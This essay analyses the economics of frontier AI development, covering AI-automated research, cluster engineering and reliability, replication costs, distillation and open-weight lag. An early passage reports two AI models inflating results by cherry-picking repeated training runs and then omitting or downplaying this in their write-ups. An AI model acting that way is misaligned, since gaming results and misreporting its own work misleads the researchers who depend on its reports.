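Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up research significantly.

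In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models the harder task of inventing a post-training technique. They compared the models' techniques with a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access.

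OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a technique that achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. The technique made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, and the best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Claude Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own. A developer using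 these models would need researchers to check the work, which would reduce the saving.

Newer models did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments.

This was a single task with a small budget, but other tests found similar weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed direction. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of a research organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models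 averaged 65%. A November follow-up, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Evidence from inside the companies is more favourable to AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments, and that the model post-trained a smaller one from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that humans made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. If those few decisions determine how the company uses billions of dollars of compute, the people making them could be worth more than before.

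The research organisation METR investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic and published its findings in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although the company states in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

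METR's finding is hard to turn into a saving on staff, because working out AI's contribution requires separate estimates for human research and training compute, both of which were growing at the same time. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI's contributions favour successes and are hard to compare with human effort. Still, the finding deserves more weight than the failed attempts at invention in judging how fast a company with both people and AI can work, because those tests measured AI working alone, which is not how developers use it.

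AI has therefore probably lowered the staff cost of a given piece of research, but it hasn't obviously lowered anyone's payroll. Developers spend part of the saving on compute for the agents and can use the rest to run more experiments with the same people. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails.

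A newcomer can rent many of the same models to get by with fewer engineers, though a leader can use each new model internally before selling it. The faster pace also makes catching up harder. If the leaders are advancing twice as fast as before, a newcomer that takes 18 months to match today's best models will then be behind by what used to be three years of progress.

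## Keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one model

A company with 20,000 accelerators and good researchers can still get little training done. A training run is a single long calculation whose parts depend on one another, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Engineers have to divide the calculation so that chips are rarely idle, and restart it quickly when something breaks.

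### Dividing one model among many chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Training also requires running records that determine how far to adjust each parameter. With the widely used Adam method, these records need six times as much memory as the parameters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The parameters and records together take up about 5.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 40 Nvidia H200 chips, not counting the intermediate results that training produces.

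Developers therefore split each copy of the model across a group of chips and run many copies at once. In this method, called data parallelism, each copy works on its own share of the text. After every step, the copies combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change, so that they stay identical. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on 16,384 H100s with 128 copies of 128 chips each. Meta combined the gradients as 32-bit numbers, so each copy had about 1.6 terabytes of them to combine at every step.

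Within a copy, engineers can divide the model by layer. A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and in pipeline parallelism each chip handles a few of them and passes its results to the next chip. The later chips have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Engineers shorten this wait by cutting the data into small pieces. With p stages, m pieces and v separate blocks of layers per stage, the idle time as a fraction of the working time is

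(p − 1) ÷ (v × m)

With 16 stages, 32 pieces and one block per stage, this comes to 47%. With four blocks per stage, it falls to 12%, but the chips have to pass results along more often.

Engineers can also split a single layer across several chips, which is called tensor parallelism. Each chip then has only part of every result, and the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue. This requires very fast connections, so developers usually split a layer only among chips in the same server.

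Mixture-of-experts models have layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. These models can also be divided by putting the experts on different chips, but every such layer then has to send each token's data to its experts and collect the results.

DeepSeek designed its V3 model around this traffic. Its H800 chips could exchange about 160 gigabytes a second within a server but only 40 between servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training and placed each layer's 256 experts on eight servers. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four of those servers, which reduced traffic on the slower connections.

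Large runs combine several of these methods. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model in groups of 256 chips, according to *Dion3* (2026). Each group had 16 pipeline stages, and the experts in each stage were spread over 16 chips.

### Where the time goes when nothing is broken

DeepSeek measured that a training step of V3 took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips. The chips were idle for about 2.1 of those seconds because of the pipeline, and updating the parameters took another 0.3. For most of the remaining time, the chips sent data and did arithmetic simultaneously. This avoided much of the delay from sending data, but it occupied up to 20 of the processing units on each chip, which were then unavailable for arithmetic.

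*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the FLOP utilization of this run as 43.7% or 38.9%. The higher figure includes all the operations in the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the text, while the lower one excludes those that training doesn't need. The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out attention and gives 35%. All three figures describe the same speed, 273 billion tokens a day, so a gap of several percentage points between two developers may come only from how they count operations.

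Meta reached 38% to 43% utilization with Llama 3. Utilization fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from about 8,000 chips to 16,000, because each copy of the model had less data to work on at each step. The 35% average calculated earlier from Meta's total chip-hours is lower, which makes sense if those hours include interruptions.

### Failures on large clusters

If one chip fails on average every N hours, a cluster of n chips is interrupted about every N ÷ n hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts N at 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most GPUs, or about 9 to 11 years. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would therefore lose one every five or six hours.

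Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, of which 419 were unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones, or one every 5.3 hours on average. Counting all causes, including software bugs and faulty network cables, an unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average, or about once per 51,000 chip-hours.

N can be much lower on another cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs that failed every 7.9 hours on average, which implies an N of about 8,100 hours. A newcomer has to measure the failure rate of its own machines, which may be higher than it expects.

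To avoid starting again from the beginning, developers regularly save a checkpoint with everything needed to resume the run. After a failure, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint as well as the time it takes to restart. As long as failures are well spaced, the share of time lost is roughly

s ÷ T + (T ÷ 2 + R) ÷ F

where T is the time between checkpoints, s the pause to save one, R the restart time and F the time between failures. Suppose a cluster fails every three hours, takes ten minutes to restart and pauses for one minute every half hour to save. It loses 3.3% of its time to saving and 13.9% to failures, about 17% in total.

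ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found a way to save training progress after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. With the same failures and restart time, this would reduce the loss to about 6.5%. On 16,384 chips at $2 per chip-hour, the difference is worth about $84,000 a day.

### What developers have improved since Llama 3

Finding the fault can take longer than restarting the job. When one chip stops responding, thousands of others may wait for it without reporting an error. Wan and colleagues describe a stalled job at ByteDance that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. ByteDance's newer system keeps tested spare machines ready, removes a whole group of suspect machines at once, and looks for the exact cause later.

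Google reduced the time lost to each failure by letting the rest of the cluster keep training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour on a run that used multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs. Waiting for replacement machines used to take ten minutes or more. The new system drops the affected chips within tens of seconds and continues at about 97% of full speed while they recover.

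| Training run | Chips | Share of time in useful operation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Several groups of TPUs | 97%, up from 85% |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 95% to 97% |

The companies don't all count time the same way. For Gemini 2.5, the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that engineers later discarded. Without those steps, the share falls to about 89%. For Gemini 1.0, *Gemini* (2023) attributes the rise from 85% to 97% to keeping spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, so that a restart no longer had to load one from storage.

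Reliability also takes extra hardware. Google's Ironwood system has 9,216 chips so that it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 1,024 chips, or 11%, in reserve to replace broken ones, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Google can presumably use the reserve chips for smaller jobs until they are needed.

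The old approach of stopping and restarting every chip after a failure is impractical at 100,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta cluster of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Connecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds with about 16,000 chips and 200 seconds with 98,000.

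The failure rate at that scale is also higher than the N ÷ n rule implies. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight chips per server, the same rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. Meta expects nearly three times as many interruptions, possibly because the machines are newer and the network spans several buildings.

Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If one group fails, the other 11 continue without it. For every 18 minutes, Salpekar and colleagues expect a complete stop of 3 minutes, 7 minutes with 11 groups and 8 minutes with all 12:

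(8 + 7 × 11 ÷ 12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

Meta tested the method once on 98,000 H100s, and the pauses totaled nearly five minutes, which would make the useful share about 72%. The 80% figure seems to depend on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. At $2 per chip-hour, raising the useful share from 44% to 80% on 100,000 chips is worth $1.7 million a day.

### Errors that don't stop the run

A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without crashing. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it can damage the whole model because its copies combine their gradients after every step. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical problems of this kind caused 37 interruptions, all traced to seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

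Google now repeats any suspicious step immediately and compares the results chip by chip. For Gemini 2.5, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware fault. Google now finds faulty chips in minutes instead of hours. Without such checks, a developer could spend weeks looking for a flaw in its training method when the cause is a single bad server.

Engineers also interrupt training. ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months, and 17% of the incidents were people stopping a job to change code or data. Over ten days, one job on 1,000 GPUs ran in 28 stretches, and its utilization rose as engineers improved the software.

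### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic. An Ironwood TPU can read 7.3 trillion bytes a second, or 3.65 trillion 16-bit parameters. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, so writing a single attempt uses about 7.3 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.3% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

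A chip can use each parameter it reads for many attempts at once, but it would need to process more than 300 attempts together to approach its peak computing speed. The real number is higher because the chip also has to read the data it has stored about the earlier text of each attempt.

Attempts also vary in length. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, *RollPacker* (2025) found that three-quarters of attempts ended within about 750 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest ran to 16,000. Towards the end of each round, some chips have finished while others are working on a few long attempts. *TIDE* (2026) identifies the same two causes of waste.

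Writing the attempts took about 70% of each training step in the RollPacker tests. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that chips can be idle or poorly used for more than 60% of the writing time. If both figures applied to the same run, that would be at least 42% of the run.

Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on how a developer arranges the work. If writing attempts takes 70% of the time at 5% utilization and the rest of the work runs at 35%, the average is 14%, which fits only the higher range. But in Olmo 3, the chips that adjusted the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time. If such chips made up a fifth of a cluster and the others wrote attempts at 3% utilization, the average would be about 4%, which fits only the lower range.

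Developers can recover some of this time by not waiting for the longest attempts. The system in *Let It Flow* (2025) moves chips from writing to training once only a few attempts remain, then moves them back for the next round. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar overlap between writing and training. But the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, which can make training less stable if the gap between versions grows.

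Better low-level software also helps keep chips busy. DeepSeek divided the experts in its V4 model into small batches, so that the chips can work on one batch while data for another is in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and cases such as reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast.

### What good engineering is worth

Suppose two teams each spend $100 million on 40 million H100-hours at $2.50 an hour. One reaches 40% utilization and the other 20%.

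| | Team at 40% | Team at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for $100 million | 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Cost of 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $100 million | $200 million |
| Time for that run on 20,000 chips | 83 days | 167 days |

The better team's skill is worth $100 million on this run. If the other team can't spend more, it has to train with half the compute. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so having half as much puts that team about five months behind.

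Differences in reliability can widen this gap. If the first team also keeps its chips doing useful work 95% of the time and the second only 80%, the first gets nearly 2.4 times as much training for the same money.

If an engineer costs $1 million a year, $100 million would pay for 100 engineers for a year. Doubling utilization on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would save about $5.6 million, enough for five or six.

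A gain of this size is realistic. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on up to 1,536 H200 chips. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that dividing the model differently among the chips raised the speed by 174%, from about 95 trillion to 261 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Pre-training took about 73 days and would have cost roughly $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the original speed, it would have taken at least 200 days and cost over $14 million.

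The starting point was unusually poor because of limits in the cluster's network, so a different team might have gained less. Low utilization is not always the engineers' fault, because no software can fully make up for slow connections between chips.

### Software for different kinds of chips

Each kind of chip needs its own low-level programs, so using several kinds takes extra engineering. Anthropic spent years on its software for this, and Forlini reports that the company's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the software cut that bill by 5%, it would save about $280 million a quarter. The same percentage cut would save a newcomer that spends $500 million a year on research compute $25 million a year, which might not justify years of work.

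Anthropic describes assigning jobs to suitable chips, which doesn't imply that a single training run uses several kinds at once. Mixing chips in one run would be harder, because the slower chips would hold up the faster ones and different chips can round numbers differently.

Rounding causes problems even when all the chips are the same kind. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another adjusts the parameters. If they round differently, the model in effect learns from attempts by a slightly different model. For A.X K2, SK Telecom had to modify Nvidia's standard training library to make the two programs match on Blackwell chips.

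Open-source tools now cover much of the basic work. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how AMD trained the model on its own chips, using freely available software for every stage, including reinforcement learning. AMD knows its chips better than any customer does, but customers can use the same tools. DeepSeek tested its faster method for V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the Nvidia version.

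Smaller developers still add their own software. *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes a model trained with two open-source tools, one for dividing the work and one for managing several clusters. The team also wrote its own programs for a few operations, which ran 1.3 to 4.8 times as fast as a standard compiler's versions. The developers of the open K2 models used Nvidia's open-source training software, but *K2-V2* (2025) mentions an in-house tool to detect faults and restart jobs.

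A later version of that tool, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), also checks for signs that training has gone wrong and, if it finds them, returns to an earlier checkpoint. Nothing stops it from returning to the same checkpoint repeatedly, so a person still has to monitor it.

Cloud companies can take over some of the remaining work by replacing broken servers and keeping spares ready, but they can't easily correct a customer's own mistakes. Wan and colleagues examined 62 cases of one common memory fault in ByteDance's large jobs and traced 41 of them to the engineers' code.

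These problems look manageable for the hypothetical developer in the first section. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the developer's run of 2,000 hours on 20,000 chips would be interrupted nearly 800 times. ByteDance and Meta have published methods that keep clusters of roughly this size doing useful work at least 95% of the time. A competent team could copy much of this work, although it would probably waste some expensive weeks at first.

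A company training on 100,000 chips has far less to copy from others and hardly anywhere to practise. Even Meta could run its full-scale test only once, and it looked for bugs beforehand by simulating the cluster on ordinary processors. A newcomer would have to learn much of the work on a cluster that costs $200,000 an hour.

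## Why repeating a result costs less than reaching it first

The cost of training a frontier model rises every year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls, so a newcomer that only wants to match last year's best model doesn't need 100,000 chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two early examples. Training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

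### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Suppose the best model of one year costs $100 million to train. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the cost of repeating that model falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year (2.83 × 1.49), to about $24 million after one year. Frontier training costs have recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the next year's best model would cost about $350 million.

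| Year | New frontier model | Repeating the first model | Repeating the previous year's frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | |
| 1 | $350 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| 2 | $1,225 million | $5.6 million | $83 million |
| 3 | $4,288 million | $1.3 million | $291 million |

A developer that only wants to match the first model can wait three years and pay about 1% of the original price. Staying one year behind the leader always costs about a fifteenth of what the leader is spending at the time, so the follower's costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as fast as the leader's. By the same arithmetic, staying four months behind would take about 40% of the leader's spending.

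Some followers have needed far less compute than this trend predicts. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 86 times as much training compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, six months of progress explains less than a factor of two. Grok 4 is an extreme case and its compute figure is uncertain, but the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 also matched a slightly older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months before it, with about an eighth of the compute. Something besides the general improvement in algorithms and chips must have helped these followers.

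### Better algorithms, and who benefits from them

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and training data:

loss = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

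The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants. Ho and colleagues increased the effective values of N and D each year, treating newer models as if they were larger and had more data than they really did. They measured algorithmic progress by the yearly increase that best fitted the results. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Growth in compute contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms did.

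In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the reduction in training compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, a reduction they put at about 22,000-fold. They trained small models with and without the main inventions and found a combined reduction of only 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate reductions were multiplied. Including published estimates for techniques they had not tested, such as mixture-of-experts designs and better data, brought the total to only about 76-fold.

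Their explanation is that the most important inventions save more compute on larger runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. In their tests, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating that trend to a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical of 2023 in their data, gives a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the saving by 3.7. Smaller inventions bring the total to 3,360-fold, but the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

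Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets gain more from new algorithms than developers with small budgets do. This is probably right for a student with one chip. It is less relevant to the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI, because even DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 run in the calculation, so DeepSeek also got the full benefit of the transformer. The large savings are also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they could have been smaller if the LSTMs had been better tuned.

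*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also cautions that algorithms may have worked better on large runs because developers were planning such runs and looked for methods to suit them. If compute had stopped growing, developers might have found methods that worked better on small runs.

The finding helps explain why copying is cheap. If an invention looks unimpressive in small tests, a developer with few chips may never discover its value. Once a large developer has shown that it works at scale, the smaller one can adopt it without repeating the tests.

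### How much of the leaders' advantage is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and know-how. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then used a regression to divide the differences in scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, advantages particular to a developer, and a remainder specific to each model.

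For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Know-how mattered more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to score 15%, after a correction for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or about sixfold a year. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the small developers used as the baseline. But efficiency also varied 41-fold among models from the same developer, so good methods don't guarantee that every model a company trains will be efficient.

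The share attributed to compute may be too high. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At that ratio, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With a lower, more plausible figure for GPT-4.5, compute would explain less of its lead over Llama 2 70B.

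The developers' own advantages are also hard to interpret because they include training on stronger models' answers. A small model trained this way looks very efficient if you ignore the compute that went into the larger one. Still, the other evidence fits the broad finding that a developer can match an old result through know-how but needs a great deal of compute to achieve a new one.

### Cheaper chips, published methods and models to build on

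Chips improve too slowly to explain a short lag between leader and follower. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, a follower that trains four months after the leader pays about 12% less for the same computation. Chips save more over longer periods, but better algorithms usually save more still. The cost of the ImageNet classifier fell 200-fold in four years. Pilz and colleagues cite research that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of four and leaves a factor of 50 to other causes.

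Followers can use published methods without paying to discover them. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can also study how a finished model behaves and work out how its developer built it. Leaders have responded by publishing less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI gave details about GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek and other open-weight developers have since published much of what the leaders now keep secret, at least for models somewhat behind the frontier.

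Open-weight models save a developer more than methods do, because the developer can download one and skip pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train in total, only about a quarter more than the original V3 needed a year earlier. DeepSeek improved its existing model instead of starting again, and anyone else could have started from the same download. However, a newcomer who does this starts behind the frontier and has to accept the model's design, including its weaknesses. The newcomer also depends on other companies continuing to release such models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was open-weight, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

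### What distillation is worth

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model it can't download. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most leading companies forbid competitors to distil their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

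At an ordinary price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid about $1 million for 13 million exchanges with Claude if the answers averaged 5,000 tokens. If the answers were ten times as long, which is possible for long programming tasks, the price would have been about $10 million, or 7% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Hiring contractors at $20 an hour to write the same number of answers would have cost $130 million if each answer took half an hour.

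But 65 billion tokens is less than half a percent of the text that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. A collection of this size can replace much of the expensive work in post-training, such as writing worked examples and grading answers, but it can't replace pre-training. The follower still needs a capable model, either its own or a downloaded one, and the chips to train it.

Distillation can also help a developer acquire new capabilities sooner. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

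Nobody has published a measurement of how much these exchanges improved MiniMax's models. Anthropic writes that distillation can provide capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but doesn't say what fraction. The company also supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the disclosure to argue that Chinese progress doesn't mean those limits are failing. In September, US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither this accusation nor Anthropic's figures show how important the practice is to Chinese AI as a whole. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

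MiniMax has apparently not responded publicly to Anthropic's figures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' accusations as groundless. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, but it doesn't address whether MiniMax broke Anthropic's terms. Answering the economic question would require different evidence, such as a comparison of two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without.

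### Wider access or a longer lead

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same improvement in efficiency. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The leader's advantage may therefore not shrink.

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its effective compute (spending multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold. A follower spends $10 million on each model and a leader spends $1 billion.

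| Efficiency | Follower | Leader with constant spending | Leader that triples its spending each time | Leader on a task where 40 is the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 74 | 40 |

The follower reaches the leader's original score of 30 after efficiency has improved 100-fold. If spending stays constant, the leader is still 20 points ahead. If the leader keeps tripling its spending, the gap grows to 34 points. The follower fully catches up only on the task with a maximum score.

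The access effect matters most for tasks where better models are no longer more useful. Recognising handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s, and some office work may be approaching it. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The performance effect matters more in research, hacking and other work where buyers will pay for the best model. Leaders strengthen this effect when they spend more or keep their methods secret.

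If a May 2025 forecast is right, many developers will be able to repeat the frontier of 2025 by 2030, but very few will be near the frontier of that year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030. It also projects that only 11 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, when the machines for that run would cost $200 billion.

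### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Open-weight models are convenient for measuring how quickly followers catch up, because anyone can test them. Most estimates take the best open-weight model and count the months since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

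| Test | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
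| Hacking version of the Epoch index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The figures for general capability from May and June 2026 are 4 and 3.4 months, and the autumn figures for narrower skills are 6 or 7 months. They don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, but one month is a small change for an estimate of this kind. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's October estimate used other tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

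Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions happen to be in its training data. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

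SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer finds something new, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead. Others then work out what it did and close the gap until the next discovery. The small gap after R1 fits this pattern. It also means an average over a few months depends on which part of the cycle it covers. In July 2026, Moonshot released a model that Axios described as rivalling Anthropic's Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, so a measurement that month could have looked very different from one in May.

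When models improve quickly, a short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons leave out models that the leading developers have built but not released.

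### What followers can't copy, and what secrecy would cost them

A follower can copy a leader's methods or its model's answers, but not its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. That difference limits how large a model the two companies can train, how many experiments they can run, and how many customers they can serve. Followers also lack the leaders' records of failed experiments and the data from their customers. Hiring can provide some of that knowledge, but followers still have to wait for someone else to make a discovery before they can copy it.

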